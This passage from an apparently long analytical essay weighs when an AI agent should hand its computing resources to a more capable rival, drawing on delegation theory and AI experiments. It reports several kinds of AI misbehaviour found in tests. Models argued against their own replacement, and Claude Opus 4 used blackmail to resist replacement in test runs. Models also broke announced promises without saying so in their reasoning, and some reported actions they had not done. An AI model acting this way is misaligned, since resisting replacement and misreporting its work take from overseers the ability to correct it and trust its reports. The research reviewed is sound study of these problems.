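Goltsman and colleagues proved that, without payments between the parties, no arrangement is better for the holder than the cap. But to set the cap correctly, the holder must know the size and direction of the rival's bias, and someone must enforce the cap once the rival has the machines.

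Dessein's finding also depends on what the rival might propose. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) models a case in which the party in the rival's position can make low-quality proposals. If the threat of a veto deters those proposals, keeping a veto is better than delegating, however far apart the two sides' preferences are within the range the model allows.

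Limits on the rival's choices can even make a less capable rival preferable. Suppose the bias is 0.2. With a fully informed rival under the best cap, the holder's average loss is about 0.029. Another rival has the same bias but can tell only whether the best dose is above or below 0.5. If the holder allows it just two doses, 0.25 and 0.75, it will choose the right one each time, and the average loss is about 0.021. The less informed rival can't use fine distinctions to push the dose upwards. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) found that for every intermediate bias, some less expert agent serves the principal better than the expert. Without limits, the fully informed rival is better, with an average loss of 0.04 compared with 0.061 for the less informed one. So the more capable of two equally biased rivals should get an unconditional handover, but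 perhaps not a restricted one.

### Measuring alignment and capability separately

A single number for bias works when the agents disagree about one quantity, such as a dose, but most goals rank many outcomes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a more general measure for situations where several principals each have an AI agent acting for them.

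The alignment measure compares the utility functions of an agent and its principal. Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no decision, so the measure first subtracts a constant from each function and divides by its overall size. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two adjusted functions, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. For example, if Charles and Francis each want to rule Milan, and the only possible outcomes are that one or the other rules it, their preferences are opposite and they score 0.

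An agent's capability is a separate measure, the share of the available gain it achieves given what the others do. Two more measures describe the group: how similar the agents' preferences are, and how well the agents overcome their differences. Sourbut and colleagues proved that any combination of the four measures is possible, so a rival's skill is no evidence that it shares the holder's goals.

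A high alignment score doesn't guarantee that two agents will agree on every decision either. In the earlier example about risk, the agents score about 0.87 on the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments, yet the rival recommends the handover and the holder declines it.

Sourbut and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best joint outcome. The limit rises as agents' preferences diverge from their principals' and as the agents become less capable, individually or together. To see which matters more, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of their four measures of alignment and capability at 0.9, and varied the fourth. The principals did better as any of the four rose, but they gained more from alignment than from capability. The researchers attribute this to how easy it is to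 coordinate in such small games, so the result may not carry over to large AI projects.

In the dosing example, the tradeoff between shared goals and knowledge can be calculated exactly. An unbiased rival that can only place the best dose within a range 0.2 grams wide gives the holder a loss of 0.0033, a third of the loss from a perfectly informed rival with a bias of 0.1 grams. The two losses are equal when the unbiased rival's range is about 0.35 grams wide. If the range is narrower than that, the holder should prefer the unbiased rival, even though it knows less.

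### Copies with different instructions

Copies of one AI system seem to be the safest case, because they run the same program. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such copies agree about a replacement. The study gave 23 language models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its current AI system with one that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor.

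An agent that cared only about the company having the better system would give the same answer in either role. Most of the models reversed their answer in more than 40% of scenarios, recommending that the company keep the current system when they played it and replace it when they played the successor. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the current system, models often raised switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same concerns when playing the successor.

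The models may have been arguing for whichever side the prompt put them on, as a lawyer would, without any wish to survive. Either way, a holder has little reason to rely on one copy's advice alone, because two copies of the same model saw the same figures and gave opposite advice about a handover.

The reversals were most common when the successor was less than 2 points better, and became rarer as the gap grew. A rival that would produce 50% more cures might therefore meet less resistance. More reasoning before answering also reduced reversals. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length reversed itself in 33% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the version that does not. Migliarini and colleagues found less bias when they described the successor as a continuation of the current system, and more when they described it as a competitor.

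Copies can also end up with different goals because different people give them orders. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents whose standing instructions were to maximise a fund's profits by sending them a message telling them to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the standing instructions in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the message. A holder and a rival both built on one of those last two models could start with identical instructions and have incompatible goals as soon as one received a new request.

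### Successors with different training

A successor may share its predecessor's design and still value different things. Hao and Ho showed that this takes little training. They trained five base models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, after removing anything that stated or implied a preference. Some versions learned that "I" meant their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others learned that it meant the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Models that learned to identify with their goal approved replacement more readily.

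The training still changed the models' preferences. The versions that identified with their weights refused a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often, even though the replacement would have performed equally well. The versions that identified with the running process refused to end that process 52 points more often.

These differences affect which systems a model will yield to. The weights versions approved handing their work to an identical system 74% of the time, but to an unrelated system that could do the job equally well only 18% of the time. The untrained models approved these handovers 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. Refusing the unrelated system was not necessarily selfish, because that system differed in every respect, including its objective. But two successors of the same base model could clearly disagree about a handover after training that never mentioned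 handovers. Hao and Ho also found that models identifying with something that can exist in several places at once, such as weights or a goal, tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves.

Telling a model that its successor shares its values may not be enough to make it accept replacement. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to resist replacement in 84% of test runs, even when the successor was described as more capable and having the same values. This scenario was as contrived as the one in *Agentic Misalignment*, in which newer Claude models no longer resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 also had only fictional emails as evidence that its successor shared its values.

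### Goals that drift

Agents that start with the same goal may not keep it through a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a simulated stock market in which AI agents had to pursue either profit or lower emissions while messages pushed them towards the other goal. All the agents drifted to some extent, but they drifted less when their instructions also said that profit was their "one and only goal".

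Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, nearly all of which kept to their goal for 30 steps. In a second test, closer to a handover, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, managed the portfolio for 30 steps and drifted from its goal of making a profit. A newer model with the same instructions then received the record of everything GPT-4o-mini had done and managed the portfolio for 10 more steps.

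Several of the newer models inherited the weaker model's drift away from the right goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. A holder that has made mistakes might therefore do better to hand over its machines without its records, unless the rival needs the records.

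Some of this drift may be a failure to undo inherited investments. In a longer version of the experiment, many models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited, and the researchers counted this as drift. The effect also varied greatly between settings, as the researchers found when they moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

Old records can also override new instructions. When Menon and colleagues switched the models' goal from profit to lower emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately.

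The drift score in the trading experiments is roughly the share of the money in the wrong stocks. For the holder of the 100 machine hours, drift is similarly the share of hours the rival would misuse. If the rival produces 1.5 cures per hour but spends a third of the hours on something worthless, it produces 100 cures, the same as the holder would alone, so a third is the most drift the holder could accept. If each misused hour also undoes 1.5 cures, the limit falls to a sixth.

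Drift is more dangerous when the handover is permanent. Suppose the rival in the dosing example makes a series of decisions, and its bias starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.01 each time. From the 29th decision, when the bias passes 0.289, the holder would do better to choose the dose itself. If the holder can take back control then, it keeps its gains so far. Otherwise the losses keep growing, and by the 50th decision they total more than the holder would have lost by choosing every dose itself.

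## How an agent can tell that its rival is more capable

In the examples so far, the holder knew what its rival could do, such as get 1.5 cures from each unit of computing power or find the best dose of a drug exactly. In practice, the holder has to estimate the rival's ability, and being less capable, it may be unable to follow the rival's reasoning. It can still have good reason to trust the rival, just as a patient can have good reason to trust a surgeon without knowing how to operate.

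### Trusting a rival's judgement

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines one agent as deferring to another if, whatever decision it faced, it would rather act on the other's opinions than on its own. The deferring agent still judges outcomes by its own preferences, so the definition suits an agent that already knows its rival shares its goals and wants to know which of them has better judgement.

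The holder can defer to the rival's choices without adopting its probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two drugs, A and B, works, and the holder thinks they are equally likely. The holder also knows that the rival will give A a 90% chance if A works, and will give B an 80% chance if B works. If the rival gives A 90%, the holder can be certain that A works, so it won't copy the figure. It should still let the rival choose, because the rival always favours the drug that works.

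Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called total trust. Let *X* be any quantity, such as the number of patients a drug would cure, and let *t* be any number. If *H*(*X*) is the holder's estimate of *X* and *R*(*X*) is the rival's, the holder totally trusts the rival when

*H*(*X* | *R*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

for every *X* and every *t*. The vertical bar means "given that". If the holder learns only that the rival expects at least 60 cures, for example, it must expect at least 60 too. The same condition implies that if the rival expects at most 60, so does the holder.

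Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust holds exactly when the holder would prefer to use the rival's opinions for any decision. Suppose trust fails because, in the cases where the rival expects at least 60 cures from a drug, the holder expects only 50. If the alternative is a treatment certain to cure just under 60 patients, the rival would choose the drug in exactly those cases, where the holder expects it to cure about 10 fewer patients than the alternative. The holder would do better to choose the certain treatment every time.

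In a variant of the two-drug example, the rival is always wrong. If A works, the rival gives B an 80% chance of working, and if B works, it gives A an 80% chance. Choosing the right drug gains 1 and choosing the wrong one loses 1. A holder that picks A has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If the holder lets the rival decide, the rival picks the wrong drug in both cases, so the expected value is −1. Total trust also fails, because when the rival gives A at least an 80% chance, the holder knows that A doesn't work.

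This rival's opinions are still useful, because a holder that asked for them and did the opposite would gain 1 every time. An agent can therefore be worth consulting even if it is the wrong one to put in charge.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the rival's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues describe an agent that expects an expert to do better on every yes-or-no question, as measured by the Brier score (a standard measure based on squared errors), but still has reason not to trust the expert. A rival that is more accurate on one measure may therefore be worse at the decisions the agent cares about.

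Trusting the rival's answers to yes-or-no questions isn't enough either. In another of their examples, a gamble gains 29, loses 3 or loses 13, depending on which of three things happens. The agent accepts the rival's judgement about the probability of every event, including how likely one event is if another occurs. But the agent's own probabilities for the three outcomes are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects the gamble to lose 0.26. The rival would take the gamble whatever its exact opinions turned out to be, so the agent would rather make this decision itself.

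### Trusting a rival on some questions only

Total trust covers every question, but most experts deserve trust on only some. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Local trust applies the same condition only to quantities that depend on a particular question, such as how much rain will fall. For any one quantity, local trust is still equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate. Dorst and colleagues think it is probably also equivalent to preferring the expert's opinions for decisions that depend on that question, but they proved only one direction of this equivalence.

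Even a locally trusted rival may not be the best one to make the final choice. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert whose opinions fit this example. There are four equally likely cases. In the first, a drug works and the rival is certain that it does. In the second, the drug works and the rival gives it a 60% chance of working. In the third, the drug fails, but the rival still gives it a 60% chance. In the fourth, the drug fails and the rival is certain that it will.

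If the rival says at least 60%, the drug works in two cases out of three, so the holder's estimate is 67%. If the rival says at most 60%, the holder's estimate is 33%. Both estimates meet the condition for trust. But if the rival says exactly 60%, the drug works only half the time, so the rival is slightly too optimistic.

Suppose using the drug gains 45 cures if it works and loses 55 if it doesn't. Without advice, the holder thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working, so it doesn't use it and gains 0. The rival would use it in the first three cases, for an average gain of (45 + 45 − 55)/4 = 8.75 cures. A holder that heard the rival's opinion and then decided would use the drug only when the rival was certain, for an average gain of 45/4 = 11.25. In the dosing example, advice did worse than delegation because a biased rival exaggerated. A rival with exactly the same goals has no reason to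 exaggerate, so the holder can gain by combining the rival's knowledge with its own.

A rival can also be more capable at only some tasks. Suppose the holder spends half of its 100 units on designing drugs and half on analysing trials, and gets 1 cure from each unit. If the rival would get 1.5 cures from a unit of design and 0.7 from a unit of analysis, keeping everything produces 100 cures, giving the rival everything produces 75 + 35 = 110, and giving it only the design work produces 75 + 50 = 125.

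Leading AI systems have different strengths. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a software engineering test, compared with 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Gemini led by 53.9% to 51.4%. An agent with equal amounts of both kinds of work would average 61.9% by using each model where it is stronger and 60.7% by giving everything to Fable. The gain is small because Fable is nearly as good as Gemini at business workflows. It would be larger if the model chosen for everything were much worse at one of the tasks. A permanent handover also covers tasks on which nobody has tested the rival yet.

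### How well AI systems judge themselves

To know whether a rival is more capable, the holder must also know its own capability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve as they became more capable.

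A second experiment tested whether experience of failure would help. Each model received nine contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that could perfectly predict its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

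By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and still earned almost nothing. Sonnet did better because it became more cautious, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. Their choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported, so the main problem was those estimates.

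Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models longer software tasks and asked them after every step to predict whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may judge themselves better.

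Overconfidence does the most damage when the holder measures the two agents differently. Suppose the holder would get 1 cure from each unit but expects 1.3, and the rival would get 1.5 but expects 1.95. Both overestimate by 30%, so the rival still correctly looks 1.5 times as productive. But if the holder expected 1.6 from itself and compared that with the rival's actual record of 1.5, it would keep its machines and produce half a cure less per unit. It should compare the rival's record with its own record instead. Past predictions are a useful part of that record, and in Critch's model of merging, control moves towards whichever agent predicted events better.

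Comparing the agents' finished work is harder if one of them is the judge, because it may favour itself, as many models did when Migliarini and colleagues asked them to judge their own replacement. An agent with this bias could see the rival's superior work and still conclude that its own was better. Some results need no judge, such as whether patients recover or whether a proof passes a computer check. Without such results, somebody other than the two agents should do the grading.

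### Finding the expert and using it

Two agents might be able to work out which of them knows more by talking to each other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four language models. The models, which had no assigned roles or leader, answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds, and then voted.

In one exercise, Pappu and colleagues had a team imagine that it had crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 items by their importance for survival. They gave one member NASA's reasoning about each item to make it the expert. The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own. Failing to recognise the expert can't explain this, because the gap was about the same (82%) when the others were told who the expert was. In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the gap was 56% when the others weren't told and 59% when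 they were. The researchers contrast these results with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest why the teams did badly. In one discussion, the expert said a portable heater should not move up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another member called these valid points, then proposed moving the heater partway up as a compromise. On the moon exercise and a third task, choosing a student president, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when non-experts deferred more often. The pattern was less clear on the yacht exercise. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. These were correlations, and the exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

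The researchers also gave stronger models 100 problems from each of five standard tests. Here the expert changed from problem to problem, because it was whichever model did best on each one. The table compares the teams with the best single model and with a perfect team that always used the expert's answer.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best member on every problem |
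|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that didn't know which member was the expert lost between 6.3% and 41.1% of the possible score compared with the last column, a demanding standard that no single model could reach. These teams of four models, talking for four rounds, did no better than their strongest member working alone. They scored within 2 points of it on four of the five tests and clearly worse on MATH-500.

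Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail mainly at using their expert rather than at finding it. The ranking exercises support this, but results on the standard tests are mixed. On MATH-500, telling the team who the expert was added 12 points and left it 4 points below the expert, so failing to find the expert lost the team three times as many points as failing to use it. Finding the expert was also the larger problem on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, while using the expert was the larger problem on the other two tests. In real work, nobody could tell the team who the expert was in this way, because the researchers identified the expert from the models' results on the same problem.

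A holder may fail to recognise that its rival is more capable, and so keep its machines. Even if it does recognise this, it may compromise by following half of the rival's plan, which can be worse than following either agent's plan completely. The holder can avoid this by letting the rival make the whole decision, which doesn't require giving it the machines.

One advantage of compromise is that it limits the harm a saboteur can do. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's performance barely fell. Suppose three members correctly rank an item 10th and a saboteur ranks it 15th. Averaging the four rankings moves the item down by about one place, whereas deferring to the saboteur would move it down by five. But averaging also weakens good advice. If the item belongs in 2nd place and only the expert knows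 this, averaging its answer with three votes for 10th puts the item 8th.

The researchers suggest that the same habit explains both results, though nobody in the sabotage experiment had expert information. How much a holder should defer therefore depends on the rival's goals as well as its skill. A holder that is confident the rival shares its goals loses a lot by compromising and gains little protection.

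### When to pass on a task

An agent can start a task itself and pass it to its rival if the work goes badly, so it doesn't have to decide beforehand which of them is more capable. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for when a weaker model should pass a task on.

Suppose the weaker model thinks it has a chance *b* of finishing the task correctly, and the stronger one has a chance *q*. A wrong answer costs *L*, passing on the task costs *c*, and each of the *n* remaining steps costs the weaker model *k*. Continuing then has an expected cost of *nk* + (1 − *b*)*L*, while passing on the task costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The second is smaller when

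*b* < *q* − *c*/*L* + *nk*/*L*.

The weaker model should therefore hand over the task more readily if the stronger one is reliable, mistakes are serious or a lot of work remains. In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.9, *L* is 1, *c* is 0.15 and *k* is 0.002. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 + 0.078 = 0.828 with 39 steps left and 0.75 with none left.

This rule assumes that the weaker model must either hand over the task now or finish it. But the model can also take one more step, see how the work is going and then decide. Shaikh finds the best thresholds for handing over by starting at the last step and working backwards. When steps use as few resources as they do here, the model should at first hand over a task only if its own chance of success is below about 2%. The threshold rises slowly to 8%, then jumps to 75% at the end, when there is nothing more to learn. In the simulation, the simple rule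 handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right, whereas the better thresholds handed over 40% and got 96% right.

Both rules depend on *b* being accurate. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes until the last moment, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The weaker model also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, although it needed just as much help. Because an overconfident model keeps the tasks it should hand over, Shaikh argues that developers should improve its estimate of *b* before they refine the rule.

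Shaikh also tried a simpler version on two real coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B. A separate statistical model estimated the smaller model's chance of success from how uncertain the smaller model was about each piece of text it produced. If the estimate fell below 50%, the larger model took over. On 257 programming problems, the smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one solved 80.9% alone. Together they solved 74.7%. The larger model took over on 37% of the problems, on average less than a third of the way through the smaller model's answer.

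The pair produced 2% less text than the smaller model alone, because stopping hopeless attempts early saved about as much text as the larger model added. The pair may still have used more computing power, since a larger model needs more for each piece of text. But acting early did save text. When the smaller model always finished its answer before the system decided whether to pass on the problem, reaching 75% took 41% more text than the smaller model produced alone. Early decisions are less reliable, though, because the estimates were little better than chance at the start of an answer and most reliable at the end.

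The experiment also shows that a rival's average success rate can overstate its chance on problems the holder finds hard. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the problems, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller one failed. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Of the 160 problems that the smaller model solved, the larger one solved 154 (96%). If a holder with the smaller model's record thinks it has a 20% chance of solving a problem, it should expect the rival's chance to be about 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.64, well below the rival's average of 0.81. The rival is still the better choice, but the holder gains less than that average suggests.

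A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it needs help than its stated confidence. Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Latent Control*, trained a small add-on that reads the weaker model's internal states as it works and predicts whether it needs help. They tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a phone. The smaller model succeeded 47% of the time and the larger one 58%. When the add-on chose which model to use at each step, the pair succeeded 60% of the time and spent 90.7% less on the larger model than if it had handled every step.

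The 2-point lead is small, and a second pair of models scored 56%, compared with 59% for its larger model alone. But in both cases, the weaker agent got most or all of the benefit of a handover while keeping most of the work. This weakens the case for giving a rival everything just because it is better on average. Splitting the work this way also depends on the stronger model remaining available whenever the weaker one calls it.

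### Why the best-looking rival disappoints

An agent choosing among several rivals will naturally pick the one with the best test results. Those results probably overstate that rival's ability, even if every test was fair.

Suppose ten rivals each publish their results from 10 units of computing power. Each truly averages 1 cure per unit, the same as the holder, but results vary from unit to unit with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. An average over 10 units therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The highest of ten such averages will typically be about 1.54 standard deviations too high, or 1 + 1.54 × 0.32 = 1.49. The top rival would seem to get about 1.5 cures per unit, like the rival in the original example, but the holder would gain nothing by yielding to it.

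Each test score was as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score tends to be too high because a rival is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

The holder can correct for this by moving its estimate back towards what rivals usually achieve. Suppose it knows that rivals' true yields average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is then 0.2² = 0.04 for real differences and 0.1 for luck, so the holder should count only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1), or about 29%, of the rival's apparent lead. If a rival scored 1.5, the holder should estimate its true yield at about 1.14 and expect a transfer of 100 units to add 14 cures, rather than the 50 implied by the raw score. If the transfer wasted a fifth of the units, the holder should expect only 91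 cures and keep the units, which would produce 100 in its own hands. With a true yield of 1.5, the rival would still have produced 120 after the waste, and the transfer would have been worthwhile.

The holder can get new evidence from a small trial. It could lend the leading rival 10 units and record the results separately from those it used to choose that rival. Luck in this trial is as likely to hurt the rival as to help it. If the rival is no better than the holder, it has only about a 6% chance of averaging 1.5 or more cures per unit again. If it does average that much, the holder can raise its estimate to 1.22. The holder already expects 1.14 cures from each unit it lends, so the trial loses no cures on average, provided the rival shares its goals and the loan wastes little.

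Published scores may be selective in another way, because companies can choose which tests to report. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of professional assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi described the company's launch charts as "as always somewhat selected". Thezvi also notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable ahead of Astra when Fable ran at its maximum setting, and level with it at a lower one.

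These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and thezvi thinks Astra is especially good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI also estimated that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable in its comparison. For a handover, the more capable rival is the one that achieves more with the same resources. A model that does slightly worse work at a twentieth of the cost may therefore be the better choice if the holder has many tasks and can tolerate some failures, though the more expensive model may be better if the holder needs one excellent result.

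The holder can settle much of this by running the trial on its own tasks and measuring what the rival achieves with each unit of resources. It should include the difficult tasks it most wants help with, since a rival that leads on easy tasks may not lead on hard ones. After a trial with ten units, the holder will still know little about how the rival would perform with a hundred, or on kinds of task it didn't test. If the rival does well at drug design, the holder has a reason to lend it more machines for that work, but should run a separate trial before letting it analyse the results.

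## Whether promises made before a handover hold after it

Even a holder that has tested its rival's abilities may want something in return for its machines, such as a say in what they produce. The rival can easily agree to this beforehand. But after the handover, the holder can no longer withhold the machines, and the rival may have no reason to keep its word.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and use it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes James Fearon's 1995 model, in which two sides divide a pot of resources. War gives each side a chance of winning the whole pot but destroys some of it, so both would do better with a peaceful division. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

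Suppose two sides are dividing a pot worth 100. If they fought over it, each would have an even chance of winning, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. One side then asks for a fortress that would raise its chance of winning to 80%, and promises to respect the even split afterwards. With the fortress, it would expect 70 from a war, so it could demand at least 70 of the pot, leaving the other side with 30 at most. The other side does better to refuse, and would even rather fight now, while it can still expect 40, than hand over the fortress.

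Fearon's example was Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Robert Powell (2006) argued that several other explanations of war also depend on large, rapid shifts in power. In the fortress example, the weaker side prefers to fight if the shift is more than 20 percentage points, because a war would destroy 20 of the 100.

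Goldstein expects the problem to be severe between people and AI systems with conflicting goals. The AI systems' power would keep growing, so both sides would expect today's terms to change. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities as one remedy.

### From shared goals to slightly different ones

Unlike states in a dispute over islands, two agents that share a goal and agree about the evidence don't care which of them controls the machines, so the rival's freedom to break its promises isn't a problem. If the rival promises to test a certain drug and later drops the test, it has found something better to do, and the holder would have made the same choice. Holding the rival to its promise would only stop it from using what it had learned.

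The problem returns when the goals overlap only partly. Suppose both agents want to cure a common disease, but the holder cares more about a rare one, which the rival doesn't care about. The holder values each rare cure at 1 and each common cure at a half. As before, the holder has 100 units of computing power and gets 1 cure per unit, while the rival would get 1.5, whichever disease they work on. If the holder keeps its units, it produces 100 rare cures, which it values at 100. If it hands them over, the rival produces 150 common cures, which the holder values at only 75.

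A promise could make both better off. The rival offers to produce 60 rare cures and 90 common ones, which the holder would value at 60 + 45 = 105. The rival would gain 90 common cures it could not get otherwise. But once it has the machines, it can break its promise and produce 150 common cures, which the holder would value at only 75. The holder foresees this and keeps its machines, which are worth 100 to it.

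Similar goals matter so much in a handover because promises are unreliable. If the holder values each cure the rival would produce anyway at *v*, a handover without a believable promise is worth 150*v*, which exceeds the 100 from keeping the resources only if *v* is greater than 2/3. With a promise the rival could not break, the holder might gain even if *v* were zero, because the rival could produce 110 rare cures and still have 40 common ones for itself.

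If *v* is 0.9, the rival still gains by breaking its promise, but the holder loses little. The holder gets 135 instead of 141, and both are much better than the 100 it would get without the handover. A slight difference in goals is therefore enough to make the rival break its promise, but the handover is still worthwhile for the holder.

The holder might also be only partly confident in the promise. When *v* is a half, it should accept the offer of 60 rare cures only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the rival will deliver them. If the rival offered 100 rare cures instead, the holder would only need to be more than 1/2 sure. But the rival would gain 100 common cures by breaking the larger promise, compared with 60 for the smaller one, so the holder has more reason to doubt the larger promise.

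### Promises that AI agents break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on six games in which players announce a move publicly and then choose one privately. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, someone who announces that they will contribute 5 tokens and then gives none ends up with 2.5 more than if they had kept their word, while each of the others ends up with 2.5 fewer.

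The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. That difference gives a holder limited reassurance, because a broken promise can hurt the holder and still raise the group's total. If the rival breaks its promise of 60 rare cures, it gains 60 and the holder loses 30, so their combined total rises by 30.

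These rates probably overstate how often an agent would break a promise to a partner. The researchers chose the models' announcements, told the models to maximise their own payout, and ended each game after one round, so the models had little reason to honour the announcements. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they chose themselves, but left that test for later work.

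They also found that most models usually broke the promise without acknowledging the breach in their written reasoning. A holder that read its rival's reasoning for signs of bad faith might therefore find none.

### Promises that AI agents cannot keep

A rival may also promise something it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind a user about something tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. They call this an empty commitment. It differs from a broken promise because anyone who knows the agent's tools can detect it as soon as the agent makes it.

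The researchers gave four small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests to do something later. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies they made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% they reported doing something they had not done. The automated judge sometimes misread honest replies as promises, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after the researchers corrected for this. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, although it was also the judge in that test.

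Access to a scheduler reduced the small models' failure rate, but only to 14.8%. They never made the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to either call the right tool or admit that they couldn't help removed more failures, but raised refusals of requests they could have met with the scheduler by 8.8 percentage points. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones cut failures by 12.5 points when the models had the scheduler, and raised these refusals by only 0.8 points.

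A rival that promises to return machines next month may be unable to do so. It may not be running then, it may lack permission to transfer machines, or its principal may have to approve the transfer, which the rival cannot guarantee. The current holder can guard against this by asking the rival to schedule the return before any machines move. Scheduling the return shows that the rival is able to keep its promise, but a rival that controls the schedule could still cancel it.

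### Handing over in stages

The holder can reduce the rival's temptation to cheat by handing over 10 units at a time, and releasing the next 10 only after the rival has produced the rare cures it promised. Under the offer of 60 rare and 90 common cures, each stage yields 6 rare cures and 9 common ones. A rival that cheats gets 15 common cures from that stage instead of 9, but the holder then stops, and the rival loses the 9 common cures it would have gotten from each later stage. Cheating therefore leaves the rival worse off if at least one more stage would otherwise be certain to follow.

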